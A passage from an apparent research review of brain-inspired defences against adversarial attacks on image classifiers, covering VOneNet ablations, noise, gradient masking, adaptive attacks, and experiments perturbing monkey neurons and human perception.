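| Filter settings drawn evenly, ignoring V1 statistics | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| No high-frequency filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No low-frequency filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Without noise, VOneNet's white-box accuracy is about 20.5%, only four points above that of an ordinary ResNet-50. Adding the same noise after the ResNet-50's first block gave less than half of VOneNet's gain on the combined score, so the filters and the noise work better together than their separate effects would suggest.

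Drawing the filter settings evenly from the range found in V1, rather than in the proportions measured there, did not reduce robustness to attacks. Removing the filters above 2 cycles per degree, which leaves a front end responding mainly to coarse detail, made the network easier to attack. This is further evidence that a preference for low frequencies is not enough to make a network robust.

The ablations also weaken the argument from the 30 networks. VOneNets with and without noise predict V1 responses about equally well, yet their robustness differs by about 30 points. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between similarity to V1 and robustness is far from resolved.

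Some later V1 front ends leave out the noise. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) compares uniformly sampled filters with V1-like ones in noise-free networks, using common corruptions as the test. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), which models the stages before cortex, also removes the noise from its VOneNets. Such comparisons can show whether V1-like filters help, but they omit the noise, which contributed most to robustness against adversarial attacks.

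### Tests at larger budgets

Two independent groups retested VOneNet with stronger settings. In *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022) attacked it on ImageNet pictures with APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack. VOneNet was comparable to adversarially trained networks at 0.25/255 and 1/255 but fell behind them at 4/255 and 8/255. Its average accuracy on common corruptions was 38.2%, compared with 38.1% for the ordinary network, so the small gain in the original paper almost disappeared.

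Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, put the VOneBlock in front of a small three-layer network for CIFAR-10 and attacked it at the standard L∞ budget of 8/255. They used 20 steps of PGD, averaging ten gradients per step, and a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks. They also replaced the V1 model with a wavelet scattering transform followed by Gaussian noise of constant size. The transform is a fixed cascade of small wave-shaped filters, derived mathematically, without neural data.

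| Network | Clean pictures | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock with V1-like noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| VOneBlock without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random fixed filters with V1-like noise | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Wavelets with noise of 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Wavelets with noise of 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

AutoAttack should be at least as strong as PGD, but it was weaker against every noisy network in the table. The networks' random responses probably still interfered with it, so the lower accuracies under PGD are the better upper bounds. VOneNet's robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at most 9.5%, compared with 31.5% for adversarial training at nearly the same clean accuracy.

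The wavelet network was about twice as robust as the VOneBlock network under PGD, with similar clean accuracy. As with pixel similarities and mouse V1, a generic substitute did at least as well as the version based on neural data. But Su and Kempe tested only one small architecture on one dataset, and the wavelet network had almost no robustness without noise.

### What the noise does inside the network

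In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) made 50 perturbed copies of each of 100 ImageNet pictures, using FGSM from random starting points, and measured how widely a network's responses to each picture's copies spread at each layer. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the spread stayed roughly the same from layer to layer, so the effect of small changes to the picture stayed small. In the ordinary ResNet-50 and in VOneNet, the spread grew. VOneNet must therefore resist small perturbations in some other way.

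Noise also turns the responses to a single unperturbed picture into a cloud, because every pass gives a different result. If an attack moves the response by less than the width of this cloud, the later layers can hardly tell the attacked picture from the clean one. To test for such overlap, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the two clouds for the same picture. In one dimension, the best possible classifier for two equally wide Gaussian clouds makes errors at a rate of

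$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2s}\right)$$

where d is the distance between their centres, s their standard deviation and Φ the standard normal distribution function. If the attack moves the centre by half a standard deviation, the error rate is 40%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If it moves the centre by four standard deviations, the error rate is about 2%. Dapello, Feather and colleagues found this pattern in VOneNet: the clouds overlapped at small budgets and separated as the budget grew.

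More noise hides larger perturbations, but it also makes images of different classes harder to tell apart. In a CIFAR-10 network with V1-like filters, clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, while the best noise level for accuracy under attack depended on the attack budget. VOneNet holds up at 1/255 but fails at budgets a few times larger because its noise hides only the smaller perturbations.

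Overlap is only part of the explanation, because VOneNet kept more than half of its gain in white-box accuracy when Dapello and colleagues turned the noise off during both the attack and the test. The gradients are exact without noise, so this is also good evidence that the gain is real. Training with noise forces the later layers to produce the same output across the whole cloud, and this stability remains when the noise is off. The 2021 study found a similar effect in speech recognition. A network trained to recognise words with noise added after a model of the inner ear was more robust than one trained without noise, even when the noise was off in testing.

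The studies differ on whether the noise must resemble that of real neurons. In the 2021 study, a VOneNet with Gaussian noise of the same size for every unit performed about as well as the original on ImageNet. Su and Kempe found that replacing V1-like noise with constant Gaussian noise cut accuracy under PGD from 9.5% to almost zero. Their attack budget was much larger and their network much smaller, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

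### A 1/n response spectrum

Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 and split their joint activity into independent patterns, ranked by variance. The variance of the nth pattern was roughly proportional to 1/n. They theorise that this rate of decline lets the brain represent a lot of detail while still responding smoothly. If the variance fell much more slowly, minor details would take up so much of the response that nearly identical pictures could produce very different activity.

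Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, built this property into a training loss. With λ_n as the variance of the nth pattern in a layer of N units, and γ_n as the 1/n target, the penalty is

$$R = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n \ge 10}^{N}\left[\Big(\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\Big)^2 + \max\Big(0,\ \frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\Big)\right]$$

The target equals the layer's own variance at n = 10. If that variance is 0.5, the target at n = 100 is 0.05. A variance of 0.1 there is twice the target and adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum, while 0.025 is half the target and adds only 0.25. The second term penalises spectra that fall too slowly, which the theory treats as harmful.

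Nassar and colleagues tested the method only on handwritten digits. The regularised networks were more robust than ordinary ones to FGSM and to 40 steps of PGD, but the researchers acknowledged that much better defences exist. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, the penalty helped when applied to every layer but not when applied to the last one alone. Flattening the spectrum of the middle layer made the network more fragile, and regularising the last layer did not undo this.

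The strongest attack Nassar and colleagues used was PGD. They did not adapt it to their method or add a gradient-free attack, which would have been a useful check because one of their networks used sigmoid units, which flatten out at large inputs and can leave gradients close to zero. A simpler penalty on the size of the input gradient gave more adversarial robustness than the 1/n penalty without producing a 1/n spectrum, so a 1/n spectrum is not necessary for robustness, at least on this task.

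### Neighbouring units with similar weights

Nearby neurons in visual cortex tend to respond to similar things. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity*, imitated this by arranging the 121 units of a late layer on an 11-by-11 grid. They added a loss equal to the average distance between the incoming weights of neighbouring units, multiplied by a strength between 0.1 and 3.

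Ten networks were trained at each strength on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. They lost less accuracy than ordinary networks when random noise was added to the weights of the output layer. The benefit was less clear when noise was added to the images. The networks generally did better than those trained to give neighbouring units similar activity, but they matched or beat ordinary networks mainly at the strongest setting. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell from 78% to between 74% and 77%.

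Truong and Hasson ran no adversarial attacks. Their hardest tests added random noise to the weights and images, so their results provide little evidence about robustness to deliberately chosen perturbations.

### Noise shaped by the effects of attacks

The variability of cortical neurons is correlated, so some patterns of joint activity fluctuate more than others. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested whether noise protects a network better when it has this kind of structure. They fed a trained network clean and modified versions of the same pictures and measured how one layer's activity changed. They then added Gaussian noise to that layer with the same covariance as those changes, so the noise was strongest in the directions the modifications affected most. Finally, they froze the network up to that layer and retrained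 the rest on clean pictures.

On Fashion-MNIST, with an L∞ budget of 0.16 (about 41 grey levels), accuracy under AutoPGD was 33% with this structured noise, 4% with equally strong unstructured noise and 0% without noise. Under the gradient-free Square Attack, the figures were 75%, 59% and 6%. Noise modelled on the effect of one attack also protected against others. Noise modelled without any attack, based on how the layer responds to random changes in the pictures, gave similar protection.

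AutoPGD was the strongest attack. Preble and colleagues do not describe averaging gradients, although their defence relies on random responses. Averaging lowered VOneNet's accuracy by six points at 1/255, so the 33% may also be too high. Even without averaging, their defence was less accurate than adversarial training under PGD at a budget of 0.1, at 57% compared with 74%. At low and moderate budgets, adding random noise to the input images generally protected the network better than structured noise did.

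## Brain-inspired defences tested with adaptive attacks

VOneNet lost six points of accuracy against perturbations of 1/255 when its designers averaged the attack's gradients over the network's noise. Some other defences modelled on biology lost almost all their accuracy under attacks adapted to them. The clearest cases are a 2017 set of saturated networks modelled on the branches of neurons and a 2024 ensemble modelled on the small movements of the eye.

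### Saturated networks

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, started from Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples, in which a unit that adds up thousands of weighted inputs also adds up thousands of tiny changes. In biological neurons, active electrical channels in the dendrites, the branches that receive inputs, limit simple addition to roughly 10 to 100 inputs and make a branch behave more like a switch. Nayebi and Ganguli therefore trained networks whose units sit far from their switching point, where a small change in the input should make no difference.

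They added a penalty to the training loss for every unit in every layer. For a sigmoid unit with total input h and output σ(h) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), the penalty is the slope of the sigmoid:

$$\sigma(h)\,\big(1-\sigma(h)\big)$$

The slope is 0.25 at h = 0 and about 0.007 at h = 5, so the penalty drives outputs towards 0 or 1. They tested the networks on handwritten digits, using FGSM with an L∞ budget of 0.25 (64/255):

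| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, sigmoid units | 0.0% | 81.7% | 94.4% |
| Fully connected, ReLU units | 0.4% | 91.0% | 94.6% |
| Convolutional | 5.6% | 83.8% | 98.5% |

The saturated networks outperformed adversarially trained networks without using any adversarial images in training, and the convolutional one lost almost no accuracy on clean images. They also resisted iterative attacks, but those attacks need derivatives too, and the penalty for a sigmoid unit shrinks the derivative the attacks use.

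A sigmoid unit with h = 20 has a true slope of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. In 32-bit arithmetic there is no number between about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 1, so the computer stores the output as exactly 1 and calculates the slope as 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. Every gradient that passes through the unit becomes zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged and the network classifies it correctly.

The unit is still easy to flip. If the absolute values of its weights add up to 100, an attacker who may change each input by up to 0.25 can shift h by 25. That lowers h from 20 to −5 and the output from 1 to about 0.007.

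Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, repaired the attack by reducing the gain of the sigmoids (the factor that multiplies h) only while computing the gradient. With a gain of 0.5, the unit above has an output of 0.99995 and a slope of about 0.00002. This slope is tiny, but it is enough because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient. The attacker then applies the perturbation to the network with its original gain.

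Brendel and Bethge trained their own three-layer networks with the penalty. In the sigmoid version, every gradient entry was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images. Plain FGSM left its accuracy at 96.6%, but FGSM with the reduced gain lowered it to 1.7%, no better than an ordinary network's 2.5%. The ReLU version's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4% after a similar repair to its output layer.

They did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would defeat the original networks. They also did not test a convolutional network. Still, their networks closely reproduced the original effect, and the repair removed nearly all of it in both versions.

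Rounding can also cause this problem in networks not designed as defences. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data that became so confident after training that the gradients PGD uses were rounded to zero. A modified loss function solved the problem.

### The multi-resolution ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, took inspiration from microsaccades, the small involuntary jumps the eye makes even when a person looks steadily at one point. These jumps are usually thought to keep the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that they also make vision more robust, because the brain classifies a stream of slightly different views instead of a single frame.

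The network receives each CIFAR picture at four resolutions (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide), stacked as 12 input channels. Each copy gets its own random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and small changes in contrast and colour. Extra linear classifiers predict the class from every intermediate layer, because perturbations that fool the last layer mostly leave the earlier layers' predictions unchanged.

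A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across predictors. The class's final score is the median of what is left, or the third-highest value when the predictors are layers of one network. Suppose an attacker has fooled one of three predictors:

| | Cat score | Dog score | Cat after subtraction | Dog after subtraction |
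|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 (fooled) | 20 | 2 | 0 | −18 |
| Predictor 2 | 1 | 5 | −4 | 0 |
| Predictor 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| Combined | mean 7.7 | mean 4.0 | median −3 | median 0 |

A plain average gives "cat", and CrossMax gives "dog". CrossMax also makes gradient attacks harder. Only a few of the scores determine each median, and they change as the attack proceeds, so the gradient changes abruptly. The random noise and shifts make it more erratic.

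Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the ensemble with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised networks, at the standard perturbation budget of 8/255. Their largest ensemble scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The best adversarially trained networks on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 73.7% and 42.7%. The CIFAR-10 figure came from only 128 images, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points. The same table lists accuracy after each stage of the attack, and on CIFAR-100 it had already fallen to 37%. The 48% figure is probably higher because it comes from classifying the perturbed images again with fresh noise.

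As further evidence, they reported that perturbations against the ensemble looked like the target class to a person, and they proposed that networks with this property will also be robust.

Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr disagreed a few months later. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) attributes the ensemble's apparent robustness to gradient masking, and its first version reported that an adaptive attack had reduced accuracy to nearly zero. That result was wrong. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced it to a bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture. The perturbation reached about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and could have grown to 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the mistake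 and published corrected figures in February 2025:

| Evaluation at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the adaptive attack | 62% | 48% |
| After the corrected adaptive attack | 11% | 14% |
| Fort's own adaptive attack on a stronger network | – | above 20% |

Fort notes that the attackers had used a demonstration version of the defence, which may be why their CIFAR-10 comparison starts from 62% rather than 72%. The stronger network, with predictions from all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in a preliminary test. Fort calls this non-trivial robustness, which is fair for a network without adversarial training, but it is less than half of both the original 48% and the 42.7% that adversarial training had reached.

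Fort also replies that some of the successful attacks changed what people see. The audience at a lecture saw two attacked pictures with a short list of classes and mostly agreed with the network's wrong answers, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If this were common, the standard test would count some reasonable answers as errors. Two selected pictures and a short list of classes can't show how common it is.

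### How often defences have failed this way

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and attacks adapted to these defences broke six completely and one partly. Adversarial training, one of the two that did not mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

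After that, most researchers began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got around all thirteen of the newer defences they picked, almost all of which their designers had tested this way. The designers had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. One of the thirteen defences sets all but the k largest activations in each layer to zero. Tiny changes to a picture alter which activations remain, which ruins the gradient much as choosing a median does.

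Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random. Not every defence collapses under adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests such attacks on defences that pass a picture through an image compressor to remove the perturbation before classification. One collapsed, but two that produce more realistic pictures lost only a little accuracy.

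*On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (Lin and Sengupta, 2025) tests networks trained with more brain-like learning rules. Standard training sends error signals backwards through the same weights that carry the picture forwards, which real neurons probably can't do. Some of the more brain-like rules send the errors through fixed random weights instead. Networks trained this way seemed more robust than ordinary ones, but the attacks had used the same random backward pass, so their gradients were wrong. Lin and Sengupta copied the trained weights into a network with an ordinary backward pass and computed the attack gradients there. This made the attacks much stronger, and Lin and Sengupta concluded that most of the extra robustness was an artefact. Their iterative attack used only three steps, so the true robustness is probably lower still.

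VOneNet's robustness is less clear. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) dropped all seven VOneNet models from a comparison because AutoAttack would not run on them, and they suggest that earlier work may have overestimated VOneNet's robustness. This failure is weak evidence for that, since most of VOneNet's gain at 1/255 remained after averaging over its noise.

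*Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) still uses basic tests, FGSM and 40 steps of PGD, to evaluate a new brain-inspired learning rule. It links the slower loss of accuracy under FGSM to the robustness of biological networks. Given the earlier results on saturated networks, a slow decline under FGSM should be a reason to check the gradients before making that link.

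### Why a similarity loss is less prone to masking

A network trained with a similarity loss is an ordinary ResNet at test time, so the attacker's gradient is exact and the same on every pass, unlike with the multi-resolution ensemble. The saturated sigmoid network was also deterministic and, in principle, differentiable, but its penalty directly rewarded slopes near zero. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the activations, so a loss based on it does not directly reward such slopes.

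None of this rules out masking, because an exact gradient can still point the wrong way. The closest precedent is a group of methods called logit pairing, which also add a loss to an ordinary network. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the class scores of two randomly chosen training pictures, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested both on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3:

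| Attack | Clean logit pairing | Logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 small steps, one start | 62.4% | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| PGD, 200 larger steps, one start | 29.1% | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| PGD, 200 larger steps, 10,000 starts | 4.1% | 5.0% | 88.0% |
| Gradient-free attack, one start | 44.8% | 54.1% | 92.9% |

The extra loss created local peaks around each picture, and PGD got stuck in them. For some pictures, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an error. The gradient-free attack, which estimates the slope from the loss at random nearby points, also got stuck, so a good score against one such attack does not prove that the robustness is real. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the accuracy of logit squeezing under attack fell from 27.0% to 1.7%. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) found a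 similarly bumpy loss around a related defence, which PGD defeated after more steps.

Gradient masking can be severe even without an unusual loss. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small, fully differentiable denoising network in front of a frozen classifier and trained the denoiser on adversarial images for at most one epoch, at a very low learning rate. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few points, while an attack that replaced the denoiser's gradient with an approximation succeeded almost every time. A version that picked one of three such networks at random, with adversarially trained classifiers behind the denoisers, had 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

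The thresholded pixel target is a specific reason for concern. With a threshold of 0.8, two pictures with a pixel similarity of 0.81 should have identical representations, while two with 0.79 should have unrelated ones. The output of a layer that followed this rule would stay constant near each picture and change abruptly farther out, which would make gradient attacks fail. The network probably learns a much smoother version, because few training pairs fall near the threshold, but nobody seems to have plotted the loss around its inputs to check.

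### Tests for a similarity regulariser

Researchers who build these regularisers often want to understand vision, not to secure a product. Carlini and colleagues argue that this makes no difference: a claim about the gap between people and machines also depends on a network's worst case, so it needs an attack adapted to the method. For a similarity regulariser, a reasonable set would be:

- PGD on the regularised network's own gradients, over a grid of step sizes and step counts, with at least hundreds of random starts for the pictures that survive.
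- A count of gradient entries that are exactly zero, and a second run with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the class scores.
- Budgets that rise until accuracy collapses. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier can score above 10% on ten equally common classes. A higher score means that the attack is failing.
- Perturbations transferred from a second network trained with the same regulariser and a different random seed, which should share more of its weaknesses than an ordinary network does.
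- A gradient-free attack that runs until its perturbations stop shrinking.
- A check of every final perturbation against the original picture, which would have caught the bug in the attack on the multi-resolution ensemble.
- An attack on the internal similarity itself.

The last of these follows an idea that Tramèr and colleagues used against several defences. The attacker picks a picture x* from another class and looks for a small perturbation that makes the regularised layer respond to x as it does to x*:

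$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \cos\big(z_k(x+\delta),\, z_k(x^*)\big)$$

Here z_k is the centred response of layer k, the layer that training selected to match the target. The attack doesn't use the class scores, so rounding in the final layer can't interfere. Suppose that at 8/255 the attack raises the similarity from 0.1 to 0.9 in both the regularised network and an ordinary one. Then the regulariser has not made that layer's representation more stable against an attacker, and any gain in the usual tests must have another cause, possibly masking. Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with a simple attack on the whole network and adding such refinements only if it fails.

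They also found that many defences made adversarial training worse when combined with it, so a regulariser offered as a supplement has to make adversarial training more robust than it is alone under the same attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, so they have taken a lot of expert time. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can design these attacks without help by giving them published image defences to break. It describes the task as hard but not intractable for early-2025 models.

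## How robust brains are, and whether human-like networks are more robust

Training on brain data relies on the assumption that a brain responds in nearly the same way to a picture and to its perturbed copy. The mouse experiments did not test this assumption. Other researchers have since tested adversarial perturbations on neurons and people, and have compared robustness with similarity to the brain across large sets of networks. Their results only partly support the assumption.

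### An attack on monkey neurons

A white-box attack needs gradients, and nobody can read the gradients of a brain. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, got around this by fitting a network to a monkey's neurons and attacking the network. (This is a different group from the one that introduced SimBA.) They recorded from 21 sites in IT, each of which picks up the spikes of several neurons, and defined the sensitivity of site i as

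$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \big|r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

Here r_i is the site's response and σ_i is the standard deviation of its responses to many clean pictures. A sensitivity of 1 means that the worst perturbation changes the response by as much as it typically varies between pictures. The same formula works for a unit in an artificial network.

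The experiment repeated four steps over six days:

1. The model was a ResNet-50, adversarially trained on ImageNet, with an added layer that turned the output of one of its late stages into a predicted response for each of the 21 sites. On the first day, this added layer had random weights.
2. For each site, PGD looked for perturbations that would raise or lower the predicted response as much as possible, and the researchers kept the one with the larger predicted effect.
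3. The monkey saw the clean and perturbed pictures in shuffled order, for 100 milliseconds each, in sessions of about five hours. The researchers counted the spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared.
4. They retrained the whole model on that day's recordings and used it to design perturbations for a new set of pictures.

The perturbations became more effective as the model improved. At the smallest budget, an L2 length of 1, they changed the neurons' responses 2.7 times as much on the sixth day as on the second. Random noise of the same length had much less effect, which may explain why earlier experiments did not detect this sensitivity.

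A perturbation with an L2 length of 1 is tiny for a 224-by-224 colour picture. Spread evenly, it changes each colour value by about two thirds of a grey level, while turning a single black pixel white has a length of 1.73. In an online test, 50 people had to tell whether two pictures shown in quick succession were identical. They detected perturbations of this size 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

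IT sites were about ten times less sensitive to perturbations than units in the last hidden layer of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. Perturbing the picture could change the response of all 21 sites, for most starting pictures. When a picture came from a category that a site responded to weakly, a perturbation of L2 length 10 (about 6.6 grey levels per value if spread evenly) could raise the site's response to 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for the categories it responded to most strongly. The perturbed pictures did not usually look like members of those categories.

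### Why the figure for IT is a lower bound

The comparison with artificial networks is biased in the monkey's favour. Guo and colleagues ran PGD directly on each artificial unit, with 100 random starts of 250 steps. For each IT site, they could only attack a model of the site and hope that the perturbation would also work on the real site. A better model would find stronger perturbations, so the true sensitivity of IT can only be higher than measured.

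Their way of averaging also tends to underestimate sensitivity. Neural responses vary from trial to trial, so the measured change is rarely zero even if the perturbation does nothing. Averaging absolute changes would count this noise as sensitivity. Guo and colleagues instead counted a change as positive if it went in the direction that the previous day's model had predicted, and as negative otherwise. If noise alone produced changes of +4 and −4 spikes for two pictures, and the model had predicted an increase for both, the average would be 0 rather than 4. But a real change also counts as negative if the model got its direction wrong, which lowers the average.

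This limits what a network can gain by copying IT. An ordinary network can still improve a lot, which is consistent with the gains from training on IT data. A network that is already adversarially trained has little to gain on this measure, because its units are at least as stable as those in IT. However, the evidence comes from 21 sites in one monkey and doesn't cover V1 or the mouse.

### From a neuron to a decision

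People and monkeys still recognise objects well, so Guo and colleagues call their result an apparent paradox. They suggest that either primate object recognition is less robust than it seems, or a mechanism in the neural population or a later brain area may correct the errors of single neurons.

The second explanation could work as follows. Suppose a later area distinguishes dogs from cats by adding up the responses of 100 sites, and each site responds one standard deviation more strongly to dogs. Changing a cat into a dog then raises the sum by 100 of these standard deviations. A perturbation that raises one site's response by three standard deviations, and leaves the others alone, raises the sum by only three. To change the decision, an attacker would have to push most of the sites in the right direction at once with an equally small perturbation. Guo and colleagues designed each perturbation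 for a single site, so their experiment doesn't show whether this is possible.

In a follow-up experiment, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*) recorded from groups of typically ten IT sites in three macaques. They chose a direction in which to shift each group's joint activity, such as raising one site and holding the rest still, and used a model to design a nearly invisible perturbation for each picture. On average, the activity moved 2.7 standard deviations in the chosen direction, about two and a half times as far as in unintended directions. The model had predicted larger and more precise shifts.

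These results can support either explanation. A perturbation can strongly activate one neuron and barely affect its neighbours, so a decision based on the whole population could survive. But if researchers can push the activity of ten sites in nearly any direction, they might also find the direction that separates two categories. Ten sites are a tiny sample of IT, and the experiments measured neural activity, not what the monkeys thought the pictures showed. Testing whether a perturbation can change what an observer reports requires behavioural experiments.

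### Perturbations that sway people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut visual processing short. People then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The adversarial perturbations to the pictures had an L∞ size of 32/255, four times the standard budget for CIFAR-10. The researchers designed them to fool ten convolutional networks at once, each with an added front layer that blurred the picture as the eye does.

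Any added pattern could make a picture harder to see, so a control condition used the same perturbation flipped upside down. Flipping keeps the perturbation's size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. People made more mistakes with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat or dog for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the targeted class more than half the time in all three groups of pictures, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

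Five years later, many of the same researchers published more precise estimates in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). In the first experiment, which had the same design and number of people, the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the perturbation than with the flipped control. The error rate was still higher, at 13.5% compared with 8.9%, when a separate group of 50 people could look for as long as they liked.

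The later experiments used budgets of 2/255 to 16/255 and no time limit. People saw two copies of the same photograph, such as an omelette, side by side, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks they chose the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. At 2/255, they chose the copy perturbed towards the class in question on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had not been used to design the perturbations did so on 85.3%. With almost 400 people in each experiment, a two-point difference is statistically reliable but very small. When people had to name what a single picture showed, they made few errors even at 16/255.

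Perturbations made on ordinary networks therefore slightly shift people's answers in a forced comparison but rarely change what they see. Even this effect does not appear with every kind of adversarial image. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers found that agreement between people and networks on such images was weak, and fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and possible answers.

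All of these are transfer attacks, so their results depend heavily on the substitute network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used a better substitute, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3. They recruited 119 people online, showed each picture for 200 milliseconds and offered nine animal categories. At an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect at the same budget. Disrupting people took roughly twice the budget needed to disrupt a second adversarially trained network to the same degree.

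The main doubt is whether the people in this experiment made mistakes at all. A perturbation with an L2 length of 30, spread evenly, shifts every value by about 20 grey levels, two and a half times the standard 8/255. Guo and colleagues, from the same laboratory, point out that above a length of about 20 it is easy to change what people see by pasting a new object into the picture. So if nine in ten people see a different animal, the picture may well contain one. Gaziv and colleagues counter that random perturbations of this length don't disturb people, and that blending in part of a real picture of the target animal didn't work either. Perturbations made with the robust network are therefore an unusually efficient way to change what people see, but they aren't invisible changes that fool people. The effect also hardly depended on viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds, whereas a longer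 look would correct a fleeting mistake.

Judging by attacks designed on a substitute model, people therefore appear much more robust than ordinary networks and somewhat more robust than adversarially trained ones. Their true robustness could be lower, because direct attacks might be more effective. The IT measurements are a lower bound on sensitivity for the same reason.

### Likeness to V1 and robustness across networks

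If resembling the brain makes networks robust, more brain-like networks should tend to be more robust. The clearest support comes from V1. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong and colleagues compared 40 ImageNet networks, 14 of them trained to resist perturbations. They measured how well a weighted sum of each network's units could predict the responses of 166 neurons in macaque V1. Networks that predicted V1 better tended to be more accurate under attack (correlation 0.77). The earlier VOneNet study found a similar link using different recordings.

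The direction of cause is less clear. Kong and colleagues also compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same architecture, and the adversarially trained version predicted V1 better. That is good evidence that making a network more robust makes it more like V1. Brain-based training relies on the reverse, that making a network more like V1 makes it more robust. The VOneNet ablations are evidence against a simple version of this claim, since the noise mattered far more for robustness than for the match to V1.

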